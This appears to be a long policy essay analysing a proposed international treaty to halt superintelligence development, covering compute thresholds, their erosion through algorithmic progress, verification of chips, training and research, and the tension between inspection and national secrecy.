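*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same compute limits as the MIRI agreement but leaves most decisions to a majority vote of a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, but the United States and China could be outvoted, which would probably make them less willing to join. The MIRI agreement gives each of them a veto, which makes joining less risky for them but also lets either one block any change.

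### How a threshold erodes

Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But unlike the explosive force of a kiloton, the capability developers get from each FLOP increases as their methods improve.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a system that needs C operations today will need C/rᵗ after t years, and it will fall below a cap of T after ln(C/T)/ln(r) years. If r is 3, a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years, and a developer could then build it without exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

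Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The study's data end in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, so the current rate may be higher. The table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column assumes that 16 H100s run continuously for a year, which gives about 5×10²³ FLOP.

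| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From the largest known run to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁶ FLOP to a year on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halves every 14 months) | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 5.3-fold (halves every 5 months) | 2.8 years | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |

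Whether a ban lasts for decades depends much more on its limits on research than on where it sets the cap. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, cutting the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would gain only 2.1 years. If slower research reduced that rate to 1.3-fold a year, the original 4.2 years would stretch to about 17.5. For the cap to hold for the 20 years that ControlAI wants, the fall could average no more than about 1.26-fold a year.

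This is why Scher and colleagues restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Without them, the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared would also have to shrink to a third of its size each year to give the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one chip in about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

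Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4, perhaps with little warning.

### Computation that the threshold misses

A model can also become more capable after its initial training run if its developer trains it further or lets it use more computation on each answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that capability comes from bigger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length when someone uses them.

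A treaty that limits only training does not restrict how much computation a model uses to answer a question. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 2×10¹¹ operations for each fragment of a word it produces, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first reasons through a million fragments, the answer takes about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much, and may be far better. The training total is the same in both cases.

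Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement deals mainly with training, and that controls on running models would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of artificial superintelligence just by running. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing ability to improve itself as a reason to slow down. If he is right, the agreement would allow people to keep using models that could do the research it forbids. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking those models to do, as well as whether anyone was using the chips to train new ones.

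Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes limits on the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them. Its example limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice the size of the largest known run. It would stop the next generation of models, but it would leave much less room for error than MIRI's cap if methods improved.

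Scher and colleagues forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP in a single run to further train an existing model, but they do not specify in their definitions whether several runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9×10²² FLOP would total nine times the limit, though none would exceed it. However, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could notice the pattern and refuse.

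A developer could also have a large existing model write training data for a small new one. Scher and colleagues count only computation that adjusts a model's weights, so writing the data might not count towards the limit. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* imagines a Chinese laboratory that trains several parts of a model, each below the threshold, and joins them after passing an audit.

Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call it "governance misspecification" when the proxy used in a rule no longer serves the rule's purpose. Compute thresholds are likely to have this problem, but they can still be useful. For now, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop companies from training larger models by the methods they know best, and they would need time to find others.

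### Whether anyone can define superintelligence well enough to ban it

Some people object that superintelligence is too vague to outlaw. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and there is no agreed test for when one becomes superintelligent. A vague ban might let a company argue that its system is not covered, or let a hostile government claim that the ban covers almost any system.

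Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that depends less on how ASI is defined. Under it, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI. Inspectors have to establish how much computation a developer used, but not how intelligent the resulting model is. A company could not defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless, just as a speeding driver cannot argue that the road was empty.

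States have banned things without setting a numerical limit. An international protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite, prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. But a definition based on the designer's purpose would not cover a company that created ASI by accident.

The presumption works well for training, where inspectors can count operations. It does not solve the problem for research, because the agreement restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and someone has to decide what counts as significant. If a team working on drug discovery found a faster way to train its model, the same method might also work for a general-purpose system, and scientists could disagree in good faith about whether to forbid it.

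The draft on the book's website is clearer about research but much broader. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes the models more capable or efficient. This leaves less room for dispute about what is forbidden, but affects many more scientists who do not intend to build ASI.

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching AI methods might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional. If Congress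 passed a similar law for AI, the courts might not uphold it.

### Which of these problems persuasion could solve

Persuading leaders that AI could cause extinction would help most with making a treaty strict. Leaders who feared extinction would accept a low cap and a broad research ban, because blocking some harmless work would seem minor compared with that risk. Much of the dispute over definition would then matter less. Governments need a precise boundary mainly when they want to allow everything up to it, and frightened governments would be content to stop well short of it.

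Greater fear of ASI could make governments willing to restrict research that reduces the computation needed for a given capability, and scientists willing to comply. A treaty's compute threshold would then take longer to become outdated. But governments still would not know how much computation ASI requires, and FLOPs would be no better a measure of capability. Even if both were convinced of the danger, the United States and China might still suspect each other of passing off general AI research as work on medicine.

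The MIRI agreement makes such suspicion more dangerous, because its thresholds stay the same when the two countries cannot agree to change them. At the threefold rate, a two-year deadlock would have the same effect as raising the cap ninefold. The drafters could reduce this risk by making the thresholds fall every year unless both governments agreed to keep them. Two convinced governments could write that rule into the treaty at the start, so that a later quarrel would tighten the limits instead of loosening them.

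## Checking limits on chips, training and research

A treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP is only useful if its members can tell when someone exceeds the cap. Inspectors would first count the world's AI chips, then monitor how owners use the chips they declare, and then search for undeclared chips. If the treaty also restricts research, as the stricter drafts do, inspectors would also have to monitor researchers and their work.

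Most proposals concentrate on declared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found much less about tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Even perfect control of every declared site would not reveal a site that inspectors did not know about.

### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies supply the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Such an international registry is still a proposal, but it needs little new technology. If a factory refused inspection, the parties could cut off its supply of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten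 think a secret factory for frontier AI chips will stay out of reach for some years because it would have to be so large and complex.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced far fewer chips to the buildings that house them, just 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

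Even a registry that was 99 per cent complete would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. They describe two ways to confirm where a chip is. One is for inspectors to visit, count the chips and install cameras, and these inspections could start immediately. The other is for the chip to answer signals from servers in known places, since the delay in its replies shows roughly how far away the chip is. The second method would spare companies the visits, but each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Current chips probably do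 not protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs, in which an auditor remotely directs a camera around a data centre, and rates the method as relatively established. Governments could practise it by checking exported chips before they need it to verify a treaty.

### Watching declared sites

A count shows where the chips are but not how they are being used. Inspectors have several methods for checking this, some much closer to ready than others.

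| Method | What inspectors examine | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Staff, code, job records, cameras | Whether a company is running an unapproved project | Usable now |
| Re-running samples | Recorded pieces of declared work | Whether the declared work really took place | Methods exist, but no computers that both sides trust |
| Sensor on a chip's power cable | Electric current | Whether the chip is doing undeclared work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
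| Meter on a whole building | Power use, at least twice a second | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulation |
| Limits on connections | Data flow between groups of chips | That separate groups are not training together | Proposal that uses mostly existing equipment |
| Recorders on outside cables | All data that enter or leave | Whether declared work explains the traffic | Design |
| Meter inside the chip | Number of operations | Total computation | Needs years of research |

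The simplest method is on-site inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would need little new equipment. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

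This is good evidence for the persuasion explanation, because two sufficiently frightened governments could begin such inspections without waiting for new technology. They would have to let the inspectors learn their companies' secrets. Resident inspectors would also struggle to detect a second team that the government kept elsewhere.

Monitoring a large site has to be precise. The largest data centre in May 2026 had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, the site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 55 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost every hour of its operation during the year.

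In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check limits on training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, meaning a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a record of each training run, with its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could match the fingerprints to the record, then pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat the computation. If repeating a stretch from its recorded starting point did not lead to the recorded end point, the record would be false.

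*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a later version of this idea for customers who want to check an AI company's work. This version allows for small differences in results, because different chips round numbers differently. Each piece of the record can be checked separately, so many computers can share the job.

If a fraction p of equally sized records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.08 per cent of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year, so 3,200 checks would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing it. At the largest site, such a run is only 0.01 per cent of the year's work, so inspectors would need about 29,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

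Computers could do that many checks, but the two sides would have to agree on whose computers to use. The developer will not send its model to a rival's machine, and the inspectors cannot trust a machine the developer owns. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Random checks also miss work that the operator never recorded, so inspectors need an independent measure of whether the chips were in use.

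### What power and network measurements can prove

The electric current a chip draws can help show whether it is training a model, because training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which changes the current. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five-second samples as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models new to it.

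They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, and tested detection software on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. The software caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which spread small updates among ordinary answers, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the update itself raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

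*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from recordings of the operator's declared work, rather than from examples of forbidden work, and flags anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make the first recordings can blind the monitor to training without triggering an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise those recordings and later test the monitor with training runs of their own.

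Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a very small model. At the false alarm rate in that experiment, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run ought to cause.

A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than 100,000 sensors. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

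Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a whole day. In small tests, it also increased the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.9 to 3.7. The results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the meter.

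Power is a worse guide to how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. When inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent in the best case.

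At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent is equivalent to 5,900 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. Power readings could help enforce a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, but a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would require other methods as well.

Inspectors could also make forbidden work difficult instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could serve customers but could not easily train a model together, and inspectors would not have to read any code. One group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half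 months, so this method is better at preventing huge runs than at enforcing a low cap.

Another option is to monitor the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that fingerprints everything that passes through the centre's outside cables. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later ask for any part of it to be checked. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

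The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables, but it would not stop anyone from training one there. Guards would still have to prevent someone from carrying the model out on a disk.

The most convenient solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant to help programmers find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the furthest from ready. Secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will have fallen by a factor of at least 400 by then.

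Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about separate security processors that engineers could add to existing chips, which they think would take less than two years to design and test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining several independent methods, some technical and some based on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, so that a cheater would have to evade all of them. It concludes that, without much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods. Leaders who feared ASI could fund that research, but it would still take time.

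### Finding undeclared sites

A government planning to cheat would probably avoid the declared sites. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach two of the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, assuming each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, except for the smallest cluster, which they did not assess.

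| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | High, and difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | Fairly high, unless concealed |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Low |
| 100 | 100 kW | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | Almost none |
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | Almost none |

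Scher and colleagues' own estimate of two years for the smallest cluster assumes that the chips work about 2.5 times as fast.

At a site with 10,000 chips, a training run could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. Satellites and investigators are unlikely to find the site that quickly, so inspectors who wanted to stop the run before then would have to discover the site earlier, while its owner was buying the chips or constructing the building. A site with 1,000 chips would take a month, but it would be much harder to spot.

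Cooling equipment is usually the most visible sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, cooling towers are common on very large commercial buildings, but only 3 per cent of other commercial buildings have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

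Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and investigators could check these one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Foreign inspectors would also need the local electricity company's cooperation to get the records, whereas they could use satellite images without anyone's permission.

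These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state concealed a site, inspectors could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Inspectors therefore depend heavily on insiders to report secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could set up these programmes quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work in a state that severely punishes disloyalty.

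A tip is only useful if inspectors can follow it up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right. An AI treaty could include the same rule, but governments would have to be willing to use it on uncertain evidence.

### Whether there is anything to inspect

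Koonin claims that inspectors would have nothing to inspect because a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint". He says that training a model looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

The largest AI projects are hard to hide. One of the largest data centres can draw as much electricity as 900,000 average American homes, and its chips come from a supply chain with fewer essential factories than many countries have car plants. Inspectors could visit these sites and count the chips, though they could not be sure from a satellite image what the chips were computing.

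Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting is right for an observer outside a data centre, but less so for one with a sensor inside. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished AI from other work on a single chip using only measurements of its electric current. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections. Software using such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it.

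Whether a credit card and a cloud account are enough, as Koonin says, depends on the size of the run. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $1,400, which a customer could put on a credit card. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, and one matching the largest known run would cost about $700 million. A customer could divide a medium-sized job among several cloud companies, so governments would need to combine the companies' records. Hardly anyone could rent enough chips for the largest runs unnoticed.

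On copied weights, Koonin is simply right. Once someone has downloaded a model, inspectors cannot find every copy or prove that none exists.

His argument will also become stronger if training methods keep improving, because inspectors can rely on the size of AI projects only while dangerous projects have to be large. Training a system that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 hidden chips about nine and a half months. If training became three times as efficient each year, after about four years the same chips could train an equivalent system in three days, and a cluster of 1,000 chips could do it in a month.

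### Checking limits on research

Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study of the methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. It found that developers could have discovered about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the draft treaty's limits for both reporting and declaring chips. Eight H100s could perform 10²¹ FLOP in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of this size.

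Two facts make limits on AI research less difficult to check. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Also, only a small number of people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so inspectors know roughly whom to watch as long as humans do most of the research.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, and these include whistleblower schemes, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves. They include resident auditors, software that monitors employees and AI systems that check all new code for forbidden methods. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

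Many methods of checking compliance have precedents in other fields. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Chief executives of large companies have to certify their companies' accounts personally, and the heads of AI laboratories could certify that no forbidden research was under way. The CIA requires its staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that these work reliably for screening.

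The most useful measure may be to inspect the training code at large declared sites for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors check every large declared cluster, the group can use its discovery only at hidden sites. Preventing the large-scale use of a new method is easier than preventing its discovery, which is almost impossible.

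Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. He calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10 per cent of the effort, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of only 1.12 a year instead of 3. Even at 21 per cent, it would take about 20 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

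Verification could therefore miss quite a lot of research and still make a cap last much longer. But proportional slowing is an optimistic assumption, because a few of the best researchers could be responsible for much of the progress, and a government might recruit them for a secret project.

The rules would burden many people who had no wish to build ASI. Scientists in related fields might have to register their plans, submit papers for approval and stop sharing code publicly. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secure rooms without their own phones while software recorded their activity. Scher warns that governments could use these powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that report only suspected violations would protect privacy better than human reviewers, if both sides could trust the software.

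Chemists and nuclear engineers already accept some restrictions on their research, but they usually work with materials that inspectors can identify. AI researchers work mainly with ideas and ordinary computers, so inspectors would have to monitor their thinking more closely to be equally sure that they were complying. Even if leaders were convinced that a ban was needed, their scientists might not tolerate decades of such monitoring.

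Scher is uncertain how well research limits could be verified. He thinks the hardest problem is secret data centres, where people could test forbidden ideas and run AI systems that do the research for them.

### What automated research and open-weight models change

AI systems that can do research weaken verification methods that depend on people. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. With 200 members, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is 87 per cent. If AI agents replace all but ten members, the chance falls to under 10 per cent. The project would also make fewer suspicious job offers and draw fewer experts away from universities.

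AI agents doing research need few chips to run. Sixteen H100s running a model with 100 billion weights can produce about 3,200 tokens (fragments of words) a second, assuming the chips are only a tenth as efficient as in training. That would be enough for around 60 agents that each write 50 tokens a second, day and night. The agents would still need chips for their experiments, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow them down.

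Automation also helps inspectors. Companies could screen everything that AI systems write on declared chips for signs of forbidden research, and few people would object that this violated the systems' privacy. AI companies already screen for other dangerous uses. But users can disguise their requests, and screening works only if nearly all the relevant chips are under inspection.

A secret project would also need a capable model. If only a few companies had one, governments could guard it, although Scher doubts that company security would withstand a determined state. A project wouldn't need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap persists,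 anyone will be able to download a model that can do AI research within a few months of companies starting to sell one.

A group that starts with an already trained model could use 16 hidden H100 chips to reach the draft treaty's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months. With 100 chips, it could reach the limit in a month.

Chips that run only approved models would be one defence. The nearest precedent, copy-protection software for films and music, has a poor record. Such chips would also not affect the millions of unrestricted ones that people already own.

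The date of a treaty therefore matters as much as its inspection rules. If governments stopped the release of new open-weight models before any such model could do most AI research, inspectors could concentrate on large clusters and a limited group of experts. If governments acted later, inspectors would have to find almost every cluster of a few dozen chips, and nobody could recall the model files people had already downloaded, even if more leaders were by then convinced of the danger.

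## Why inspection conflicts with secrecy

A government can refuse an inspection method that works. An American inspector who reads the code at a Chinese data centre can confirm that nobody there is running a forbidden project, but she also learns how the company trains its models, and American companies could copy those methods. If she notes where the power lines and cooling equipment are, her government learns what to sabotage or bomb. Chinese inspectors in Texas would learn the same things about American companies and their data centres. Leaders who sincerely want a ban may therefore still keep inspectors out.

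### How a deal can need more access than is safe

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete, because a state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would notice cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

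One explanation is that inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance. In one model, a state could arm, and another state offers it concessions not to. Inspections must make cheating likely enough to fail that the first state is better off complying (the transparency requirement). But they must not reveal so many of its weaknesses that the inspecting state would do better to attack or start an arms race (the security requirement). No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

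Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a deal saves two states 10 between them. An attempt to cheat has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a state 50 and loses it 2 either way, so cheating is worth 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8. The state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, so it must get at least 8 of the 10 to stay in the deal. That leaves at most 2 for the inspecting state, which will break the deal if its inspectors' discoveries are worth more than that in a conflict.

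The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers. It leaves out the discount on future gains and assumes that one side loses whatever the other gains from its secrets.

| Inspections | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance needed | Value of secrets learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 40% | 75% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Limited visits, few secrets nearby | 80% | 77.5% | 1 | The deal holds |
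| Limited visits, many secrets nearby | 80% | 82.5% | 3 | No deal |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 85% | 4 | The inspecting state exploits what it learns |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding these programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, if China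 refused to open a site to inspectors, that would not prove the site held a secret AI project.

Archives can show that governments worried about spying, but it is harder to show that this worry stopped a deal, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can use spying as an excuse. It can also propose inspections in bad faith. Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators sometimes asked for access that their own government would never have granted, because they were confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

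### Where AI fits

The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Wider use means an inspector is likely to come across more unrelated secrets.

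Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to send inspectors inside. Governments can tolerate this because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

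The prospects for agreement are worst for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and put five in this zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and it has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group, and suggest regulating how states use it instead of what they possess.

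Five cases are weak evidence, and nobody seriously tried to ban motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe were also considering limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to distinguish a targeting system from a commercial one. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP covers both military and commercial systems, so inspectors need to know only how much computation was used. The parts of such a ban differ on the two variables.

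| What inspectors check | Telling permitted from forbidden | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | Fairly easy for large clusters, hard for small ones | Where a country's computing power is and how much it has |
| Training runs | Possible with sensors or access to code, hard from outside | Training methods, data and commercial plans |
| Model weights | Hard, because the numbers do not show what a model can do until someone runs it | The model itself, if they can copy the file |

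Weights are clearly in the dead zone. An inspector who copies them has the model itself, whereas touring a uranium plant does not give an inspector a bomb. Chips are easier to inspect. They are used throughout the economy, so inspectors might see unrelated secrets, but they can count the chips without reading what is on them.

A strict cap on training, whatever its purpose, needs less intrusive inspection than a rule against dangerous uses, but it gives up more of the benefits that Koonin thinks voters will demand. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the period between the world wars, when governments could not limit military vehicles because factories could convert civilian ones to military use so quickly. Governments could have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have verified the ban without inspections, but they would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries.

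### The dispute over nuclear tests in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake with seismometers. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

Soviet leaders objected that inspectors enforcing a nuclear test ban would be spies. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Premier Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that any more would amount to espionage. The Americans had wanted between 12 and 20. In December 1962, Kennedy told Khrushchev that the United States had come down to between eight and ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). He offered to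 accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He also conceded that a tremor needing inspection might occur near a secret military installation, which he called "a real problem".

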